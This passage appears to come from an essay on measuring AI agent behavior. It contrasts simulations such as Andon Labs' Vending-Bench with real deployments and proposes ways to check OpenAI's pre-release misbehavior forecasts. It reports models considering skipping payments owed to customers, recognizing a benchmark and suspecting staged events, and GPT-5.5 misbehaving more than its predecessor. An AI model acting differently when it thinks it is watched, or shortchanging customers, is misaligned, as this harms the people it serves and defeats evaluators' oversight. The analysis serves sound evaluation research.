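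The comparison is even harder when a model suspects it is in a simulation. AI Engineer (2026), the website of a software conference, shows a slide from Andon Labs in which Claude Fable 5 considers skipping a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from its paper. The model suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, and it came twelfth. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, told PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that models behave "very differently in real life compared to in simulation". He may be right, but the accounts of the two businesses include no matched measurement of the difference.

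Andon Labs could compare behavior in a simulation and a real business by running the same model with the same prompt in both during the same month, and counting how many of the refunds it owes it pays. The company now has more real businesses where it could do this. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that its agents run stores and cafés without a human decision-maker. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents come up with their own businesses and compete for real profit. Early entries mostly lost money, including one that made four sales and lost $177. The benchmark ranks agents by profit, so someone would also have to record how they treated customers to learn about their ethics.

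### Forecasts that are still missing

OpenAI has taken a first step toward forecasts for long agent tasks. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it used the new model to replay its employees' coding sessions, and it reports that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Neither of its accounts compares this forecast with what GPT-5.5 did after release. Simulated GPT-5.4 sessions closely matched real ones, which supports the simulation but doesn't test a forecast. The researchers also replayed only the last turn of each session, so they would miss problems that build up over several days of work.

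None of the 20 categories concerns generosity or fairness, so OpenAI's results can't show whether a model that splits money evenly in a dictator game would treat people fairly in real use. A developer could find out by replaying conversations in which a model negotiates for a user, and grading how the model treats the other side. The developer would first have to define fair treatment, which is harder than defining a false claim about a tool.

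OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the grading instructions, made the forecasts and checked them against data that only it can see. Outsiders can use WildChat to make their own forecasts, but they can't check them. An outside evaluator could publicly register a forecast and have the company run an agreed grader on its real traffic after release. The company would have to share only the resulting rates, not its users' conversations.
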